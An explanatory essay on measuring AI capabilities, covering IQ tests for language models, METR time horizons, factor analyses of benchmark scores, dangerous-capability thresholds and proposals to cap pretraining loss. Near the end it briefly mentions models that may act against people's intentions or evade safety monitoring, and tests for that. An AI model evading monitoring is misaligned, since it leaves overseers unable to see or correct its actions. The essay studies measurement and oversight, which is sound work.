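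When a four-year-old earns an average score, a psychologist can expect the child to follow a simple story, ask for what she wants and notice when someone is talking nonsense. The test covers little or none of this, but among children these abilities tend to go along with the answers on the test. Nobody has shown that the same is true of a database, so the norms don't carry over.

The same score stands for the same ability in two groups only if the test has what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of passing each question, whichever group they belong to. One of Binet's own tests would violate this condition if it were given to a machine. In 1908, repeating seven digits was a test for age twelve, because only children with a well-developed memory and attention could do it. A tape recorder can repeat seven thousand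 digits, but an examiner who credited it with the memory of a twelve-year-old would be misusing the norm, because the task does not test in a recorder what it tests in children.

Invariance can also fail between groups of people, for example when adults had taught only some of the children Binet tested the days of the week. But all of those children had learned to talk, remember and judge in broadly the same way. There is much less reason to expect the same pattern in an AI system, and lopsided results like ConceptNet's are evidence against it.

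### IQ scores for language models

People have given language models many IQ tests, and the journalist Maxim Lott regularly publishes results on his website, Tracking AI. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on a public test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. It scored 116 on a test whose questions had not appeared online. The first score would place o3 above more than 99 percent of people and the second above about 86 percent, so they can't both be good estimates of the same ability. The gap may come partly from o3 having seen the public questions, or discussions of them, during training, and partly from differences between the tests. Either explanation makes 136 a poor description of how o3 compares with people.

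Mohan Reddy's *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) rejects such comparisons altogether. Reddy gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, tasks based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, and converted the results into IQs between 85 and 121. He scored the answers twice, once with a simple right-or-wrong check and once with AI models as judges. On the knowledge tasks, every model got a perfect score on the right-or-wrong check but only 25 to 62 percent from the judges. Reddy concludes that applying a theory of human abilities to language models is a category error.

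Reddy's results do not support such a broad conclusion. When two ways of marking the same answers disagree this much, the most likely explanation is that at least one is faulty, which is a reason to check the marking before giving up on the theory behind the test. The paper's summary also describes the right-or-wrong scores on knowledge tasks as close to zero in one sentence and perfect in another. An IQ of 121 would have a clear meaning only if a representative group of people had done the same tasks and been marked the same way. Reddy may well be right that human norms do not fit language models, but the argument from measurement invariance supports that view better than his experiment does.

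### How long the tasks take people

METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then checks which of them an AI system can complete. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

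Kwa and colleagues fit the same kind of S-shaped curve as Epoch to each system's successes and failures, but they measure a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of a little under an hour, but its success rate reached 80 percent only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, a system with a one-hour horizon that succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks should succeed at about 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

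The horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Ho and colleagues note that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95 percent interval ran from 6 to 98 hours, because the system had completed so many of the tasks that few were left to show where it would start to fail.

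Time horizons and Epoch's index agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a system's capability value accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62 percent. When Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155 on the index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 19 points higher. If the launch relationship still held, Fable 5.2 would have a horizon of about 200 hours (five working weeks). METR could not have confirmed such a figure with the tasks it used in February. Epoch has also since made time horizons one of the inputs to its index, so the agreement between the two is now partly built in.

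METR's method avoids the main problem with the IQ tests because it assumes only that a task took a person a certain time, not that a system has the abilities a person would need for it. A horizon of 14.5 hours describes performance on one collection of tasks, chosen partly because a computer or a simple rule can check the results. It is not a mental age, and it doesn't mean that the system can do everything a person can do in two working days. Nor does it mean that the system works for 14.5 hours itself, since it may finish in minutes. METR later compared fields and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software work.

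An hour is a true unit, unlike a year of mental level or a point on Epoch's index, because a two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task. But hours measure the length of the tasks, so a system whose horizon goes from one hour to two has not become twice as capable. The data also don't show that this gain equals the gain from ten hours to twenty. METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, which makes the two gains look the same and is convenient because progress then follows a nearly straight line.

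The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix the same problems. If that gap held for all the tasks, a one-hour horizon based on the contractors' times would be about 3 to 12 minutes based on the maintainers' times.

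## Do AI benchmark results lie along one dimension?

Epoch AI's equation gives each AI system a single capability value, a simplifying assumption made by Ho and colleagues. Researchers have tested that assumption much as Spearman studied his schoolboys, treating AI models as the pupils and benchmarks as the school subjects. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, and a single component often accounts for most of the variation in scores. But the samples mix old models with new ones and small models with large ones, which would make almost any two benchmarks correlate. The case for a single dimension is weaker among models of the same generation, which are the ones people usually have to choose between.

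### How large the first component is

The early studies disagreed about the number of dimensions. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. That count was fragile because the study had barely more models than tasks. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on twelve tests and found one general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gives the average correlation between those twelve tests as 0.73. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the general factor explained about 66 percent of the variation. He adds that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, and that they found little evidence that the models could reason about new problems.

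In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found one large factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. It accounted for 75 percent of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which compares the factors in the real scores with those in random tables of the same size. Even random numbers produce some factors by chance, so a factor counts only if it is larger than chance would normally make it.

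Zhu ran the same check on 96 configurations from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of July 6, 2026. Each configuration was a model at one reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation, equivalent to 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, whereas random numbers would rarely produce a component equivalent to more than 1.79. No second component passed the check.

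Krakauer found an even larger share, 90 percent, for 19 models on five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

The abilities of AI models seem much more closely correlated than people's, partly because of the method of calculation. The general factor in people accounts for about 40 to 60 percent of the variation. In Zhu's data on AI models, for example, the first of three factors accounts for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks share, but 94.5 percent if the analysis uses the models' ranks instead of their scores. The choice of models also affects the percentage.

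### Old and new models in one sample

Suppose developers release four models in each of three years. In the table below, the first number is a model's coding score and the second is its chemistry score. All the numbers are invented.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30, 30 | 30, 10 | 10, 30 | 10, 10 |
| 2025 | 60, 60 | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |
| 2026 | 90, 90 | 90, 70 | 70, 90 | 70, 70 |

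Coding and chemistry ability are unrelated among models from the same year. Of the two 2026 models with the highest coding scores, one is among the best at chemistry and the other is among the worst. Yet across all twelve models the correlation is 0.86, and the first principal component accounts for 93 percent of the variation. The correlation arises entirely because the average score on both tests rises by 30 points a year. Coding scores would not help a chemist choose among the 2026 models.

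Spearman adjusted his school rankings for age to avoid the same problem. A sample of AI models from several years resembles a class of pupils aged three to thirteen. Epoch AI warns about this in its own data, where results on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Differences in size can have the same effect, because larger models tend to do better on most tasks.

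Researchers adjust for release date or model size by predicting each score from one of these and then analyzing only how far each model is above or below the prediction. Kearns (2025) adjusted for size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Zhu and Krakauer adjusted for release date.

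| Study | Adjusted for | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | release date | first component's share of all variation | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | release date | first factor's share of common variation | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | size | average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The adjustments lowered every figure, but a sizable general tendency remained, and all ten correlations in Krakauer's data stayed positive. The size of Zhu's drop is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The models' shared growth therefore probably explains part of the first component, but doesn't explain all of it.

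Whether to adjust for release date depends on the question. Zhu points out that newer models really are better, so the adjustment removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. That progress should be left in when measuring how far AI has come since 2023, but taken out when choosing between two models released in the same month.

### What fell after early 2024

Analyzing each period separately also holds release date roughly constant. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 percent among four later models. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a single sample, the share stayed above 90 percent because the older models still dominated the calculation.

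According to Krakauer, all the labs took the same approach in the first period, training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then the labs began to specialize. Some released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The numbers are weak evidence for this, though it may be right. Four models are too few even for parallel analysis, as Krakauer acknowledges, and with seven or eight, one or two unusual models can change the result a lot. The benchmarks had also become easier for the best models. When models score close to the maximum, the real differences between their scores shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation. Correlations then fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. Zhu's figure of 79.4 percent for 2026 does not show that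 the general component recovered, because that sample again mixes models with different release dates.

### Is the general factor only model size?

Kearns raises a more basic objection about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers often report benchmark scores as if they were capabilities. In Kearns's data, a standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. A model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network, accounted for 47 percent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is largely a stand-in for size. If so, a model's score on it mostly reflects a design choice the developer already knows.

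Kearns proposes a different model, in which size influences several abilities and each ability influences the scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model, the dominant factor splits into three main ones, which account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and working out dates. The second covers formal reasoning and spotting sarcasm, and the third covers keeping track of objects through many steps.

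Kearns calls the single factor illusory, but the thesis contains evidence against this. A version of the model with the S-shaped curve but no term for size split the factor in almost the same way, into 41, 37 and 14 percent, so accounting for size cannot explain the split. The new model predicted scores on left-out tasks better than an existing method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within the range of chance. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores directly, the first component's share fell only from about 62 percent to about 49 percent.

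Size may be one cause of general capability, but the argument also assumes that a factor closely tied to size must be a substitute for it. Age predicts children's mental levels very well, yet examiners still learn something from the level because some children are ahead of their age and others are behind. Similarly, more than half of the differences on Kearns's factor are unrelated to size.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the same leaderboard but reached a different conclusion. They analyzed over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored consistently higher on the general factor, but size made little difference to most of the benchmark factors. They take the general factor to be real and size to be an important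 reason why models differ on it.

### Overlapping benchmarks, related models and missing scores

The choice of benchmarks can also produce a large first component. Suppose that mathematical ability and writing ability are unrelated. With one benchmark for each, neither component accounts for more than half of the variation. If an evaluator instead uses one writing benchmark and four mathematics benchmarks that correlate at 0.9 with one another, the first component accounts for 74 percent of the variation and could be mistaken for general ability, although it reflects only mathematics.

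In this example, the writing benchmark's loading of zero would reveal the problem. The real studies do not show this pattern. But loadings give no information about abilities that no benchmark in the sample tests. Zhu, for instance, left out the only benchmark with images, because keeping it would have cut the sample from 96 configurations to at most 66. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. The small gap suggests that overlap is not the main reason for the correlations, at least for the kinds of benchmark compared.

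The models also overlap. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the open leaderboard are modified or merged copies of a few base models, so 4,000 entries amount to far fewer than 4,000 independent test-takers. The copies make estimates look more precise than they are and bias the results toward the model families with the most versions. Their effect on the first factor is hard to guess. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent.

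Researchers also have to decide what to do about missing scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis of the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, filled each gap with scores from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar results on some benchmarks will have similar results on others, which is close to what the analysis is supposed to test. Zhu avoided this assumption by using only the 96 of 421 configurations with complete records, but models tested on every benchmark may not be typical of the rest.

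### What the first component leaves out

In that analysis, Epoch AI found that the first component accounted for about half of the variation. A second component was borderline, close to what chance could produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or running a factory in a video game, but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The author showed the list of benchmarks to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude," referring to Anthropic's model. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's.

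The author uses this result to compare two explanations of the first component. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one separately, but scores rise together because customers want models that can do everything. The second component slightly favors the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The author calls the evidence "not very strong."

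Krakauer draws a bolder conclusion from the correlations that remained after he removed the first component. Seven of the ten were negative and the average was −0.24, so he infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But arithmetic alone would produce such an average. His five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once he removes it, each model's leftover scores add up to nearly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. If the leftover scores vary about equally on all five benchmarks, their average correlation must be close to −0.25, whether or not any trade-off exists.

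The leftover correlations can still show which benchmarks group together. GSM8K and HumanEval remained positively correlated at 0.53, and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.59. These pairs are also strongly correlated when the scores are adjusted only for release date, at 0.90 and 0.86. Under Spearman's check for a single factor, the product of these two correlations should match the products from the other two ways of pairing the four benchmarks. It is 0.77, but the averages Krakauer reports imply that neither of the other products can be above 0.5. Correlations based on 19 models are rough, but these point to at least two kinds of ability, one for carrying out routine steps and one for solving hard problems.

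The leaderboard data contain a similar hint. Hardy and colleagues found that models with a format for chat and instructions did much better on the factor specific to IFEval, a benchmark of following precise instructions, and tended to do worse, though less consistently, on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Nobody assigned the training methods at random, so the difference may have other causes. Some of the leftover patterns may also have little to do with ability. A statistical model with separate factors fitted well even after they had shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so these patterns do not closely follow what the benchmarks are meant to test.

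These smaller patterns matter most near the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, adjusting for how the models were made and who made them, about 90 percent of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model stayed in the top 1 percent.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight dimensions, or skills, including understanding long documents, answering specialist questions and graduate-level reasoning. The skills stayed nearly the same when the researchers left out 30 percent of the models.

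The number eight depends heavily on how Maimon and colleagues chose it. They kept components that accounted for more variation than a single task does, and also required the components together to account for 85 percent of it. The first rule is lenient, since about eighteen components would pass it in a table of purely random scores for 60 models and 44 tasks. Their method also keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors solutions in which each task depends on only a few of them, which tends to divide a general factor among several narrower ones. They do not claim that eight is the one correct number, and their result is compatible with a general factor, just as verbal and spatial ability are in people.

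A single test that doesn't correlate with the others would more directly challenge the idea that results lie along one dimension. Warne argues that nobody has found such an exception among human mental abilities. Haznitrama and colleagues gave AI models a version of Raven's matrices, in which a person works out which figure is missing from a grid. Psychologists consider it a standard test of reasoning about new problems. The models' scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on ordinary benchmarks. But the comparison covered at most ten models, and with ten the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Most of the models also did worse with images than with text in general, so they may have misread the figures rather than failed to reason about them.

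### Why two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything the others don't. Four of the twelve benchmarks were of this kind, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Zhu chose two ways to answer the question before doing the analysis.

In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four work benchmarks formed a separate factor after adjusting for release date. They did not, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four benchmarks grouped together, but the estimates were imprecise.

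The predictive test leaves out one work benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. If one dimension is enough, a model's average on those eleven should predict the scores as well as several factors do. The average accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the left-out scores, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The improvement was small, but chance would not easily explain it. The improvement was about as large for the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to paid work.

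The two results are compatible because parallel analysis makes it very hard for a second component to pass when the first is this large. In the unadjusted scores, the first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variation, one per benchmark, which left 2.47 for the other eleven components. Random data have no dominant component, so their second component can reach 1.57 by chance. To pass, the real second component would have needed almost two thirds of the remaining variation. It reached 0.91, or 37 percent of the remainder, compared with 9 percent for each component under an even split.

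Parallel analysis can detect weaker factors in a larger sample, because the components that arise by chance shrink as the number of models grows. Kearns also used it, on 4,395 models, and kept five factors. A small sample that shows only one factor may therefore be too small to reveal a second.

The predictive result held when Zhu predicted the scores with weighted sums, but reversed with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Zhu also left out the work benchmarks one at a time, so the other three were always available to help predict the missing one. Leaving out all four at once would have been a harder test. Zhu recommends that anyone who introduces a new benchmark run both the structural and the predictive test. A benchmark that passes neither mostly remeasures how recent a model is.

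### What would show that one dimension is enough

A study would need many models from the same few months, only one from each family, to show convincingly that benchmark results lie along one dimension. Every model would have to take every test under the same conditions. The researchers would choose the tests before seeing any results and include the abilities most likely to vary independently, such as interpreting images, operating a computer for hours, recalling facts and solving hard mathematics problems. After they removed the general factor, the remaining correlations should be no larger than chance would produce, and the sample should be large enough to reveal a second factor of practical importance.

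They would also have to predict whole groups of tests from the rest. For example, they could leave out every test with images and see how well a single score from the other tests predicts the results on those. The prediction could not be perfect, because scores vary partly by chance. If a test has a reliability of 0.9, even perfect knowledge of each model's ability would account for only 90 percent of the variation in scores. A single score is enough if it comes close to that limit and a full profile does no better. None of the studies described here has met all these conditions.

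Even such a result might not hold for future models. If the deep explanation is right, training a model intensively on one kind of work should also improve it at unrelated tasks, and one dimension should continue to describe new models well. If the contingent explanation is right, scores rise together only while developers keep investing in every ability, and one dimension would no longer describe new models well once they stopped. Correlations among existing models cannot show which explanation is right, but a developer could test this by training two copies of the same model on different kinds of work and giving both the same wide range of tests.

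## What does one score hide about a particular AI system, and when does that matter?

Suppose one AI system succeeds at 70 percent of coding tasks and 70 percent of chart-reading tasks. Another succeeds at 95 percent of the coding tasks and 45 percent of the chart-reading tasks. Both average 70 percent, so a score that weights the two skills equally rates the systems the same, just as Binet's rule put two quite different eight-year-olds at 7.6. The two skills may be strongly correlated across AI systems, but that doesn't help someone who has to choose between these two systems.

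| What the job requires | System with 70 and 70 | System with 95 and 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 70% | 95% |
| Charts only | 70% | 45% |
| Both | 49% | 43% |
| Either one | 91% | 97% |

The last two rows assume that failures are independent, so getting the code right does not change a system's chance of misreading the chart. The success rate on a job that needs both skills is then the product of the two separate rates, which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the even system and 0.95 × 0.45 = 0.43 for the uneven one. If two skills average *m* and each lies *d* away from that average, the product is (*m* + *d*)(*m* − *d*) = *m*² − *d*², so for a given average, any unevenness lowers the success rate on such a job.

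Failures are rarely independent. Vague instructions, for example, may make a system fail at both parts of the same job. If failures overlap as much as possible, the even system completes 70 percent of the jobs and the uneven one 45 percent. If they never overlap, both complete 40 percent. So when a job needs both skills, the even system's lead could be anything from zero to 25 points. Even the separate scores don't show how large that lead is, so measuring it requires a trial of the whole job.

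The uneven system does better when either skill is enough, for instance when the answer can come from a program or from a chart and someone can check it. Someone who knows the separate scores can also use one system for code and the other for charts. If the systems fail independently, this raises the success rate on jobs that need both skills to 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5 percent.

### Research agents at OpenAI

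Real systems can be as uneven as the invented one. OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. The company published success rates for this work in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

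The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved complex inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users. A manager who knew only the overall success rate of 46 percent would expect four or five successes from ten tasks of either kind, but the separate rates imply about eight for monitoring and two or three for inference code.

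OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, describes how the company produced earlier figures of this kind. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by how long a person would probably need. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

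Researchers choose what to delegate, so the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, at the success rates above. If 39 of every 100 tasks were monitoring, the overall rate would be 46 percent. If researchers noticed that the agents were better at monitoring and raised its share to 60 of every 100, the overall rate would rise to 57 percent with the same agents. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain some of the rise.

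A success rate also excludes work that nobody delegates. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up very little of its agents' output. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgment. The gap between what agents do best and worst is therefore probably wider than the gap between 79 and 25 percent.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

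A system can also be inconsistent at a single easy skill, giving the right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find simple. One question asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

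Kelly and colleagues began with AI mistakes that people had shared on social media. They identified the elementary skills involved and wrote new questions that each tested only one skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. The finished exam has 544 questions in families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of an original question and three variations, which change such things as the wording, objects or layout.

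The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of a question, these five averaged 85.8 percent, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent. Each of the five could solve every family of related questions when it needed only one success in several tries, so they had the necessary abilities.

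Requiring consistency also separated models that otherwise looked almost equal. Kelly and colleagues compared twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models solved 98.5 to 100 percent of the families when one success was enough, but 18.6 to 92.4 percent when they had to be consistent.

An average can't show whether a system's mistakes are random or predictable. Suppose a system is right 97 percent of the time. If its mistakes are random, it will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, but a hundred in a row only about 5 percent of the time. If it always fails on the same 3 percent of questions, a user who learns to recognize them can trust it with the rest. Someone who reads every answer may not care much about the difference. A company that uses the system to process 10,000 invoices overnight will have about 300 errors either way, but it can send the difficult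 invoices to a person only if it knows which ones they are.

Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped the models much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in AI models. According to the paper, ordinary image benchmarks mix perception with language, knowledge and reasoning, and models can partly solve some questions from the wording alone. A separate score for images may therefore be too broad to show how well a system sees.

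Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, their results do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. The share of visual errors also depends on how many of the questions had images. But all the models answered the same questions, so the selection can't explain why models that nearly tied when one success was enough differed so much in consistency.

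### Separate thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers test for the most dangerous abilities one at a time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for it, a developer might have novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without the model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

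An average could hide such an ability because weak results in other fields would offset it. Suppose a developer tests two systems in ten fields and sets a danger threshold of 80 in biology. One system scores 60 in every field. The other scores 90 in biology and 55 in the other nine, for an average of 58.5. The second system has the lower average, but only it passes the threshold. Its poor results in law or chess would not make it less useful to someone who wanted to build a weapon.

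Anthropic made a decision of this kind about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record on Epoch's index, but Anthropic offers it only to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, and it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic could not have decided this from the record, because a model can gain points on the index by getting better at programming or mathematics without becoming more helpful with a new pathogen.

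A separate threshold can't be more reliable than the test used to check it. In his review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgment but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. He had raised a similar worry about an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he accepted the safety level Anthropic had chosen but wrote that the company's process for choosing one "is breaking down."

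Separate thresholds also let a developer restrict one model without stopping its other work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities, and moved work on it to more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power its researchers allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent the following week. Their increased use of other models offset about 85 percent of that decline. The restriction therefore addressed a specific risk in Astra but did little to slow OpenAI's research as a whole. Anyone who wants to slow AI development in general needs a measure of general progress.

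### Trends and the pace of progress

A single index is more useful for following AI progress over several years, because any one benchmark is useful for only part of that time. A profile of sixty benchmarks would have missing scores in every column, and readers couldn't tell from it whether progress had sped up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this question using four measures: its own index, METR's time horizons, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML's machine learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked which best predicted the later results. On the first three measures, progress had clearly accelerated. The best description was one straight line for ordinary models and a second line, for reasoning models, that started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

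The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. Epoch also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, which makes it easy to train models to do better. So a headline index can accurately show faster progress on its own benchmarks and still exaggerate progress in work whose quality is harder to check.

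In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection that no scale of AI capability has equal steps. This matters for claims that progress is accelerating, because stretching the upper part of a scale can turn a straight line into a curve.

Some comparisons of pace need only a ranking of models. If a laboratory's best model today is level with one that a competitor released four months ago, the laboratory is four months behind. An observer can also record how long each new model stays in first place. These comparisons still depend on which tasks the index includes, but they do not require a gain from 150 to 160 to represent the same improvement as a gain from 160 to 170.

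### One number as a speed limit

A simple number also appeals to people who want to limit how fast developers advance. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set out standards for limits on computing power, but the standards apply more widely. A limit should slow progress, keep doing so when companies try to get around it, and allow reasonable experts to largely agree on whether a company has complied. A numerical cap does well on the last standard if everyone agrees on how to calculate the number.

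In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. He published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

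Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees problems with using it as a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks such as programming, and the pretraining loss does not reflect these gains. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index:

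| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The first three models have almost the same loss, although their scores differ by 22 points.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost and without weakening the model, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A cap on pretraining alone might push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions.

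Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a developer might evade a cap based on pre-training loss. The loss is an average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss as soon as a Z appears, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers would keep discovering better training methods while the cap was in force, then use them all at once when it ended.

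They support the cap anyway because it would gain time and because a concrete number is harder to argue around than a developer's own written case that its model is safe. They think developers could add other limits later, and that a neutral third party should decide whether each developer has complied.

Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan wants developers to track a capability score for the finished model, such as Epoch's index, test whether the model can evade safety monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would therefore still use a headline score. His figures are evidence against pretraining loss in particular, and they rely on another single number, the capability score, to show what the loss misses. But a high score on mathematics and programming does not show whether a model can hide its actions from a monitor, so he wants a direct test of that.

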